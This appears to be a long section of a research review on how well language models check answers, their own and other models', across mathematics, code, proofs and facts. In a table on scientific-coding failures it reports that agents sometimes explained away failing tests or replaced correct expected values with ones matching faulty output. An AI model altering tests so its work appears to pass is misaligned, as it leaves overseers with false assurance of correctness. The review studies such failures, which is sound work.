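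A second experiment could show the verifier two wrong solutions to the same problem, both ending in the same wrong result, one written by the verifier itself and one by another model. If the verifier is biased toward its own work, it should accept its own solution more often. It would have to write that solution without reconsidering, because otherwise any remaining errors would be ones it had already failed to catch. Rewording the solution in another model's style would then show whether the bias depends on familiar phrasing or on the reasoning.

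Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, comes close to the second experiment by changing only who appears to have made an error. He planted the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. The simplest mistakes were of the kind "1 + 1 = 3". He defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's) / (success rate when the error is the user's).

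Fourteen models without reasoning training could correct errors presented elsewhere, but mostly carried on when the same errors were in their own replies. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, with no further training.

This makes it more plausible that reasoning training teaches models to use a checking ability they already had. Tsui found that words such as "wait" and "hold on" were almost absent from ordinary instruction-training datasets. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 of them in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on about 5,300 examples of error correction cut the blind spot by 76%.

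However, planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and not corrected, then showed them to the models again as if they came from the user. The models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. They could have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they preferred familiar reasoning, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. Hiding the authorship of a natural error therefore helps little. This fits the results of Lu and colleagues, whose models did worst at checking their own answers even though the prompt attributed every answer to a student.

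### Agents that can run tests

All these models judged their answers by reading and reasoning. An agent with a computer can also run its program and look at the result, which gives it information that its weights do not contain. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by running ten agents three times each on TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 tasks done by typing commands, such as repairing a broken mathematical proof until it compiles.

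An agent's final result doesn't show how well it checked its work, because it may have already fixed the errors it found. So the researchers used three language models to find the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, and to record what the agent's next checks showed. They then replayed the run up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests. This gave them both the agent's verdict on that solution and its official test results.

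The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions in some way, although their instructions did not ask them to. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time, but when it reported no error, it was right only 52% of the time. The agents detected only 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired only 49% of the errors they detected.

That last figure is low mostly because the first solution was so often wrong. On average, 31.9% of first solutions were right, which is 319 out of every 1,000. The checks passed 90.3% of the right ones, or 288, and about 38.6% of the 681 wrong ones, or 263. Of the 551 solutions that passed, 288 were therefore right, which is 52%. (The published figure is 51.5% because the researchers averaged the agents' separate results.) If 70% of first solutions had been right, a "no error" result from the same checks would have been correct 84% of the time.

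On the measures used for other verifiers, the true acceptance rate was 0.90, the false acceptance rate was 0.39 and the verifier gain was about 20 points. Reasoning models gained far less from rereading their own answers. Some of the 20-point gain may come from pooling easy and hard tasks.

| Agent | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | "No error" correct | Gain | Detected errors repaired |
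|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 18 points | 24% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 51% | 25 points | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 15 points | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 18 points | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 15 points | 75% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 20 points | 49% |

The strongest agents detected the smallest share of their own errors, so the gain was no larger for them than for the others. As with the reasoning models, they were not necessarily worse at checking. They were much better at repairing errors, and across the ten agents the repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy.

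The detection figures may be somewhat too low. GPT-5.5 improved by 29 points between its first and final solutions, but errors that it detected and then repaired account for only about 19 of those points (51% of solutions were wrong, half of those were detected, and three quarters of the detected ones were repaired). The other ten points must come from wrong solutions that the study did not count as detected. Either GPT-5.5 changed them for other reasons, or the judging models missed some detections. On 20 runs with human-checked labels, the three judges got 77–87% of the labels jointly right.

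Luo and colleagues also tried to teach better checking. A weaker agent produced a complete solution, and then a stronger one took over to check and repair it. Training the weaker agent on only the stronger agent's checks and repairs raised its success rate by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. Training it on the stronger agent's whole run, including the stronger agent's first solution, raised the rate by 1 to 9 points. An agent seems to benefit from seeing checks applied to the kind of mistakes it makes.

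### Tests that share the code's mistakes

When a model writes tests for its own code, the tests are only as good as its understanding of what the right result would be. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined what goes wrong on 17 tasks from finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. Errors in this field are hard to see because a faulty program can run without an error message and produce plausible numbers.

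Being able to run code helped in many cases, but the benefit was uneven. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a correct program in 32.9% of trials when it had to answer in one go, and in 65.9% when it could run tests and revise. GPT-5.6 Luna's chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its chance of succeeding in all three did not rise.

The researchers then studied all 249 trials in which an agent had submitted a finished program that turned out to be wrong. Three language models classified the weaknesses in each agent's checking, and a fourth settled the 145 cases in which they disagreed. One trial could show several weaknesses.

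| Weakness | Share of failed trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | Testing only a perfect cube, when the program failed on distorted shapes |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | Treating the symmetry of a matrix as proof that the formula was right |
| Tests shared an error or untested assumption with the code | 28.5% | Misreading a material constant in both the program and the expected results |
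| Agent explained away or adjusted a failing test | 12.0% | Replacing a correct expected value with one that matched the faulty output |
| Agent changed the code after its last test | 6.0% | Submitting an untested revision that produced impossible values |
| Tests were too loose to fail | 4.4% | Allowing an error larger than the quantity itself |

The 28.5% is the clearest case of a model failing to check its work because the work is its own. In the example, Kimi K3 misunderstood what a material constant meant and relied on that misunderstanding both to write the program and to calculate the expected test results. The program passed all of the model's own tests but failed four of the five official checks. Running the code could not have exposed the mistake, because the tests compared one wrong number with another. The share could be higher if some of the missing cases have the same origin,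 since an agent that did not think of distorted shapes while programming is unlikely to think of them while testing.

These percentages cover only failures. Agents whose programs were correct may have written equally narrow tests and been lucky, so the study cannot show how much any of these weaknesses raises the risk of failure.

Programming skill was also a poor guide to testing skill. In a separate exercise, 15 models wrote tests that had to accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests met this standard. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54.1% on programs and 74.3% on tests. The models ranked differently on the two tasks, but subtracting one score from the other would not give a generation-verification gap, because the scores measure different things.

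Hamdi and colleagues therefore tried having a second model do the testing. It could run the program but not read its source code. With GPT-6 Astra programming and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, the estimated chance of three successes in three attempts was 88.8%, the highest in the study. Hamdi and colleagues did not try either model alone with the same tools, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using a different model and how much from using a tester that had not seen the code.

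## One model checking another

Testing a single pair of models, like the programmer and tester in the finite element study, shows little about what the second model adds. It is more informative to have every model in a group answer the same questions and then judge all the answers. The results form a grid with a row for each verifier and a column for each generator. Self-verification fills only the diagonal, where moving to a stronger model changes both the answers and the checker. Along a row, the answers come from increasingly strong models while the checker stays the same.

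The rows matter for supervision because each shows the same verifier checking stronger and stronger generators. A person who oversees steadily improving AI systems is in that position, and so is a developer who uses an older, trusted model to check newer ones. The overseer can keep up if strong generators' errors are as easy to spot as weak generators' errors, but will catch a shrinking share of errors if they are harder to spot.

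### Fifteen models in both roles

Zhou and colleagues built such a grid from GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions on logical and scientific reasoning. Each model wrote 64 answers to every question. When verifying, the models explained their reasoning before judging an answer correct or incorrect. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models.

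Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers (the true acceptance rate) on easier questions, but their error detection rate showed no steady trend with difficulty. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites the finding from this work that 49.0% of correct answers were wrongly rejected in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest.

Verifiers appear to reject correct answers to hard problems because they often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On a hard problem, the verifier's own solution may be wrong, and it then rejects a correct answer that disagrees. Zhou and colleagues had a model search the verifiers' written reasoning, and it found mistakes of this kind in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Because a verifier that works this way has to solve the problem again, it loses most of the advantage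 of checking an answer over producing one.

The generator's strength mainly affected error detection. In the example mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Detection fell similarly in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier. Verifiers accepted correct answers more reliably, with acceptance rates above 70% in most pairings and close to 100% for the strongest generators.

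A strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, while a weak model also makes them on easy ones. To control for this difference, Zhou and colleagues calculated error detection using only problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and true acceptance using only problems that every generator got right at least once. The fall from 68% to 17% therefore reflects differences in the generators' answers to the same problems.

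Mistakes in the benchmarks' answer keys could explain only a small part of the fall in detection. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed an error. But even if the verifier accepted every such answer and caught 68% of the genuine errors, three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed errors would have to be correct answers for detection to drop to 17%.

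A likelier explanation is that strong models make errors that are harder to spot. In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, a strong generator would overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong result. Weak generators contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. A separate model that searched the solutions for such obvious mistakes found fewer of them as generators became more capable.

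Most of these models do not reason at length before they answer. In additional tests, two reasoning versions of Qwen3 served as verifiers, and they too caught fewer errors from stronger generators. Unlike the other verifiers, they also caught more errors on easier problems. The reasoning versions only judged answers, so the grid leaves out the hardest case for a verifier, a generator that has already checked its own work at length.

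### Tests and scores

The same pattern appears with other kinds of verifier. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge solutions that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes wrote for GSM8K problems. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of the 14B model's, with no clear difference among the three largest sizes. Part of the rise may come from differences in which problems each model got wrong, because the researchers did not restrict the comparison to problems that all the models sometimes failed.

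Iyengar found the same pattern even when no model does the checking. HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, includes tests for each task, and other researchers later added many more. Iyengar used the original tests as the verifier and the larger set to determine which programs were correct. Across 17 generators, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the generator's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

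| Verifier and task | Wrong answers accepted, weaker generator | Wrong answers accepted, stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 32% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 83% (Qwen3-32B) |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 12% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 55% (Qwen2.5-14B) |
| Original HumanEval tests, programming | 1.5% (Vicuna-7B) | 31% (GPT-4o) |

A test runs the program and compares its output with the expected output, so persuasive writing cannot affect whether the program passes. The most likely reason for the result in the last row is that a strong model's faulty programs work on most inputs and fail only on unusual ones, which a short list of tests tends to miss.

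Reward models give an answer a score instead of a verdict, so how often they accept wrong answers depends on the pass mark. Iyengar compared how 19 of them scored wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. With one fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only nine, about as many as chance would produce. The reward models had given higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, right and wrong, but were no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

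Something similar may explain part of the fall that Zhou and colleagues observed, since their verifiers also accepted more of the stronger generators' correct answers. But a verifier that gives only a yes-or-no verdict has no pass mark to adjust. Even when there is a pass mark, adjusting it requires answers already known to be correct, which someone overseeing a system more capable than themselves may not have.

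### How much a stronger verifier helps

Song and colleagues made a smaller grid from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 base models. With the same generator, larger verifiers achieved larger gaps, but with the same verifier, the gap shrank as the generator got larger. It could shrink because a better generator leaves less room for improvement, because it makes subtler errors, or both. The gap alone can't separate these causes, but the error detection rates in the larger grid show that better generators do make subtler errors. When a small model checked a larger one, filtering did not always improve accuracy.

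In the grid of 15 models, those that solved more problems were also better verifiers on the whole, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It changed when Zhou and colleagues looked at three levels of difficulty separately:

- **Medium problems**, which the models solved 40–50% of the time: balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own problem-solving ability.
- **Easy problems**, solved 80–90% of the time: balanced accuracy rose steadily at first, then steeply once the verifier could solve about 90% of them itself.
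- **Hard problems**, solved 10–30% of the time: in mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off near 0.65 after some early gains, however able the verifier. In the other two areas it barely rose at all.

A balanced accuracy of 0.65 could mean, for example, that a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 20% of the time, only about 29% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of nearly nine points.

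On hard reasoning questions, verifiers did worse than guessing, probably partly because of how the questions were sorted. Questions counted as hard if models answered them correctly 10–30% of the time. Most of the questions offer three or four options, so random guesses would be right 25–33% of the time. The hard group therefore includes many questions on which models tend to choose a particular wrong option. A verifier that makes the same mistake will approve that option and reject the right one.

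The plateau in mathematics also depends on the models used to define "hard". These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can solve many of the problems they could not. The plateau is therefore better understood as a limit on checking problems that are hard for the checker's own generation of models than as a fixed limit on checking these particular problems.

A strong verifier is not always worth its cost. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage narrowed on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and when the generator was strong. In these cases, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about ten points. A weak verifier can therefore look nearly as good as a strong one because neither catches many errors.

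Checking helped fairly weak generators most. On mathematics problems that the models solved 70–80% of the time, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead fell to 2.5 points. Across all the questions in a subject area, filtering usually reduced the difference between a weaker and a stronger model by 30–50%.

### Model families and shared errors

A verifier's usefulness depends on whose answers it checks as well as on its ability. Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Verifier gain was largest across families. More capable models gained more from checking other families' answers, but no more from checking their own. Reasoning training also improved verification across families, though it weakened verification within them.

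Part of this contrast may come from differences in generator strength. The Qwen3 models are all strong generators, while the other families include the weaker Llama 3 models, whose errors are more frequent and more obvious. A Qwen3 verifier would therefore gain more from checking other families' answers even if sharing a family with the generator had no effect on verification.

The link between similar solutions and false acceptance appeared between model families as well as within them. Lu and colleagues represented the content of each solution as a list of numbers and calculated how close two models' solutions to the same problems were on average. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose. A second measure of similarity showed the same trend. However, two accurate models will often write similar solutions because both are right, and accurate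 generators make errors that are harder to detect. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect ability rather than shared ways of reasoning.

A fairer test keeps the wrong answers the same and changes only the verifier. *Verification Mirage* (2026) does this with medical questions about images. Six models each judged a fixed set of wrong answers written by all six, without being told which model wrote each one. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the answer was its own. This is better evidence of a problem specific to self-verification than the earlier comparisons, but it does not separate the effect of bias from that of missing knowledge.

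Different models can also share mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, a model accepted 51% of them. At least six of the eight models accepted the same wrong answer for a third of the answers, compared with about 15% if their errors had been independent.

Taking more votes helps little in this situation. When Iyengar replaced one randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine chosen the same way, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, and acceptance of correct ones rose from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised acceptance of correct ones. The judges' mistakes there varied enough for a majority to outvote many of them.

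In a cascade, a cheap model answers every question and a verifier decides which answers to replace with those of an expensive model, so any wrong answer the verifier accepts is left in place. Rajput and colleagues tested a cascade on difficult mathematics problems that the cheap model got wrong 39% of the time. As the verifier, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. About 96% of the answers GPT-4.1 accepted were correct. But it rejected 46% of all answers, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. The expensive model would then have to answer nearly half of the questions, an expense the cascade was meant to avoid.

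Errors that the verifier misses are also missing from any statistics based on its verdicts. In one run, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained the cheap model. Judging by GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but the true figure varied between 14% and 32%. Only marking answers against an independent key revealed the difference, so the researchers recommend regularly checking a small sample this way. They also argue that a verifier trained similarly to the generator would miss more errors, but their experiments varied only the models' capability.

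### Grading written proofs

In most of these experiments, a solution counts as right if its final answer is right. A written proof can reach a true conclusion through invalid steps, so a verifier has to judge the argument. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models as verifiers on three collections of proofs. The proofs were written by language models for Olympiad-level problems and graded by human experts. The verifiers saw neither a reference proof nor a marking scheme. In the two collections marked out of seven, only proofs with full marks counted as correct.

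Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a modest spread for models of such different sizes. However, the small open models were less consistent than the leading commercial ones. When the researchers asked for each verdict three times, the share of proofs that received the same verdict every time was up to 25 percentage points lower for the small models.

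The study counts a flaw as a positive, so its "false negative" is a flawed proof that the verifier accepts and its "false positive" is a correct proof that the verifier rejects. The small models' disadvantage came almost entirely from accepting flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 points higher than the commercial models' rate, while the two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points on average.

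The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. One prompt called for a strict step-by-step check and led every model to reject many correct proofs. It lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, while the best and worst models' averages were only 11 points apart. Those averages therefore depend partly on how much this one unsuitable prompt affected each model's accuracy.

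Naik and colleagues found two common ways that GPT-OSS-120B, one of the small models, missed errors. It either repeated the faulty argument and approved it, or silently supplied a missing step and gave the proof credit for it. To find out whether the model could do better, they had Claude Code, a programming agent, search for prompts that would expose the errors in 140 flawed proofs. One of the resulting prompts uses the model's tendency to supply missing steps. It asks the model to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needs a real repair.

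At least one of 12 such prompts led the model to the right error in 137 of the 140 proofs, according to the paper's detailed account of the experiment, or 135 according to its introduction. Both figures overstate how well the model would work as a verifier. The search for prompts continued until it had covered these particular proofs, and GPT-5 Mini, not a person, had identified nearly all of the errors. The strictest single prompt led the model to the error in 108 proofs. Rejecting a proof whenever the model objected under any of the 12 prompts would also throw out many correct proofs, since under some single prompts it wrongly rejected more than a third of them.

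The researchers therefore ran a second search for a combination that would also accept correct proofs. The combination they found makes 12 calls to the model, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are favourable. On ProofBench, one of the three collections, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which the model gave the same verdict every time rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

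Much of the improvement came from using different prompts. Twelve calls with the same prompt did less well because they tended to repeat the same mistakes. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt. The combination of prompts also helped models it had not been tuned for. These results support the claim that small models can recognise many errors that they normally miss.

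The answer to the paper's title question is less clear. On IMO-GradingBench, the largest collection, GPT-OSS-120B with the combined prompts accepted 14% of flawed proofs, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 accepted only 5% without the combined prompts. The collection also includes the 200 proofs that guided the search, which favours GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.2 therefore still has a large advantage for users who worry mainly about convincing but false proofs. The study does not measure how well the six models write proofs, so it cannot show whether any of them checks proofs better than it writes them.

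Small models come closer to large ones at judging proofs when they have a correct proof to compare with. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave each judge a reference proof and a marking scheme, which makes the task easier than verification as defined here. On 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at matching human pass-or-fail decisions, at between a quarter and a hundredth of the cost. When Grayzel combined three cheap judges on the full collection of 1,000 proofs and required all three to approve, 85.5% of the proofs they passed were correct.

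Stricter grading procedures have not removed the trade-off between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a procedure for AI agents that grade solutions to advanced mathematical questions. With one recent model, Luna-6, the procedure cut wrongful acceptances of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. But the agents also rejected more correct proofs, and their overall agreement with human graders did not improve.

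## How the gap differs between kinds of task

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics and programming, where answers are clearly right or wrong. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three classes of generation-verification gap:

- Computational gaps arise when finding a solution takes more work than checking it. Researchers can mark the answers objectively, but the skills involved come from training examples too scattered to trace.
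- Factual gaps arise when a model recognises a fact that it cannot recall. Researchers can mark the answers objectively and can, in principle, trace each fact to particular sentences in the training text.
- Aesthetic gaps arise when a model or a person can tell good writing from bad but cannot write well. There is no objective way to mark the results, and the training behind them is even harder to trace.

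The gap can also be reversed. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work on a "generative AI paradox", in which models seemed better at producing things than at judging them.

### Puzzles and calculations

Solving a large Sudoku puzzle can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers or changes to the numbers given at the start. Song and colleagues used a four-by-four version, in which every row, column and two-by-two block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. They gave each model 288 puzzles and asked it to reason in writing both when solving and when checking. The checking prompt stated the rules and included a worked example that checked every row, column and block.

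Only three of the 21 base models gained more than one point from filtering their own answers. The table shows those three and some of the others.

| Base model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 2.0% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 4.5% | −1.8 points | 2.7% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9% | −0.9 points | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | −0.8 points | 0.8% |
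| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 7.2% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 2.0% | 1.2 points | 3.3% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 points | 25.8% |

Qwen-2 72B nearly tripled its accuracy, a much larger gain than any of these models made on GSM8K. But about three quarters of the grids left after filtering were still wrong, and a few lines of code would have rejected all of them. If the puzzles were equally hard, these figures imply that the model was about 3.6 times as likely to accept a correct grid as a wrong one. The same calculation gives a ratio of 4.5 for Llama-3.1 70B. Llama may therefore have been the better checker, and gained less because it produced so few correct grids.

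Song and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many examples of mathematics being checked but little Sudoku, so only the largest models could work out how to apply the rules. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. Size cannot be the only factor, because Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B are the same size and solved about the same share of puzzles, yet filtering hurt one and helped the other.

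Lu and colleagues compared nine benchmarks and found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME (a mathematics competition for high-school students), which were easier to check relative to how hard they were to solve. Gains were smaller on tests of factual, scientific and everyday knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. This difference matters mainly when one model checks another, since models gained little from checking their own answers on any task.

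Lu and colleagues point to the complexity argument described earlier for Sudoku and 3SAT, but their puzzles were too small for it to matter much. The Sudoku grids had only 12 blanks in 81 cells. Solving a 3SAT problem means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list has at least one true part. These problems had at most eight variables and eight clauses. In the paper's example, making one particular variable true satisfies every clause, so a random guess is right half the time.

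A more likely explanation is that a verifier can test each row or clause separately, without reconstructing the solution. But in matrix multiplication, the obvious way to check an entry in the result is to calculate it again. A quicker test multiplies both sides of the equation by a column of random zeros and ones and compares the results, but it saves little work on the four-by-four matrices that Lu and colleagues used.

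Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the difference between the groups. The knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so their wrong answers include deliberately tempting options. Verifier gain also pools answers across questions, which inflates it most when questions vary widely in difficulty, as AIME problems do. AIME was also an outlier, possibly because some models were trained on similar problems.

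### Proofs that a program checks

Formal mathematics is the extreme case of easy checking, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis mentioned earlier illustrates. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who found the proof with Claude, released it on 20 November 2026. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the release was only source code for Lean, a system in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with no paper.

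Producing the proof took months of expert-guided work, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of the first reactions. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean code has about 17 million lines, and checking it took a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of formal mathematics.) They answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on 12 November:

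1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checking program?

Programs can do nearly all the work on the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools compared the theorem it proves with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, because nobody can read 17 million lines to check that no definition changed along the way. Lean's kernel, the core program that tests each step, accepted the proof. So did several other checkers written in different programming languages, which makes an unnoticed bug much less likely. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so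 they rest on no other unproved assumption.

The first question needs human judgment. If the formal statement included contradictory conditions, for example, the kernel would accept a proof of it that had no bearing on prime numbers. But people only have to examine the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof. In this case, mathematicians had written the statement before the proof existed, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The project also used its definitions to prove a known theorem about primes, which would probably have exposed any serious mistake in them.

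The kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof. But it rejects any argument that isn't written out in full formal detail, however sound the idea, so the generator has to do much more work. Torres describes a contrasting case from the same week, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis written by a person. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If they had found none, that would have been much weaker evidence that the proof was correct than passing a formal check.

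A formal check also does not show why a theorem is true. Rubinstein's guide to the proof for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Because a program checked the proof, the result is not evidence that Claude is better at judging proofs than at finding them.

### Facts

Song and colleagues expected checking to add little to factual answers, because a model that has never learned a fact usually cannot work it out. They tested this on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly and gained only 0.3 points when it kept the answers it rated most likely to be correct. None of the 21 models gained as much as one point under either of two filtering rules.

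The models gave immediate labels, which had also been erratic in arithmetic. The method alone does not explain the missing gap, because Qwen-1.5 7B gained more than seven points on GSM8K and lost about one on Natural Questions using the same kind of label.

Davidson and colleagues found a clear gap when they controlled what the models had learned. They used language models to help invent 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and included a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2).

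After each pass through the sentences, the researchers tested recall ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and recognition ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?") with questions that never appeared in the training text. To offset any tendency to say yes, they worded each recognition question in two ways, asking whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

In every model, recognition developed before recall. For a while, models could judge answers with accuracy well above chance but could produce almost no correct answers themselves. The gap generally closed with further training, but it never closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, which developers use to monitor learning, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

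The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off, so a gap that had closed could open again. Recognition settled at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained on the invented facts for longer.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the answer to each fact in all the training sentences and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one, but when asked whether a given answer was correct, they accepted both the old and the new. Nothing in the training text marked the old answer as wrong. This fits the theoretical result described earlier about the value of labelled mistakes. After such an update, asking for the answer is more reliable than asking whether the old answer is correct.

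### Recall and recognition in commercial models

Researchers outside OpenAI and Google cannot see how often a particular fact appeared in the training data of GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3. Davidson and colleagues therefore chose real facts that differ in how widely people write about them: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024.

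The results followed the same order as in the training experiments. The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, could recognise but not reliably recall facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both with the best-covered facts. Share prices reached this last stage for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. Checking is therefore easier than recall mainly in the middle stage, and the averages over all years discussed earlier showed almost no advantage beyond guessing.

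Basketball games from around 2013 are in the middle stage. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people, one of them right, who disagree about a score from that period. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it is right only half the time. If they instead ask it to judge each of their proposed scores, and the two verdicts are assumed to be independent, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both 10% and neither 18%.

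Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not improve its recall, which stayed at 45% of the facts. This is what one would expect if the model fails because it doesn't know the facts. At medium effort, it accepted more of the true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61%, down from 64%).

Some verdicts came from guesses about the test rather than from memory. In one reply, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a set of lottery numbers on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate. Several models also refused to produce some answers, especially lottery numbers, but none refused to judge an answer. A refusal counts as a failure of recall, so part of the measured gap reflects caution.

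### Why the factual results differ

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because Natural Questions covers facts that appeared often enough in training for models to both recall and recognise them. This cannot be the whole explanation, since every model answered most of the questions wrongly. It would also have to be true that the models could not recognise the correct answers to most of the questions they got wrong. Neither study measured whether they could.

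The two studies also define the gap differently. One compares a model's checking accuracy with its recall, while Song and colleagues measure how much accuracy improves when a model filters its own answers. Suppose a model recalls 1% of a set of facts and judges proposed answers as well as GPT 5.4 judged the 2013 basketball scores, accepting 80% of the true ones and 12% of the false ones. Its checking accuracy is 84%, which is 83 points above its recall, but filtering its own answers would raise its accuracy only from 1% to about 6%. If it recalled nothing, filtering would gain nothing, because there would be no correct answers to select. Song and colleagues' measure is therefore small at the stage where recognition is furthest ahead of recall.

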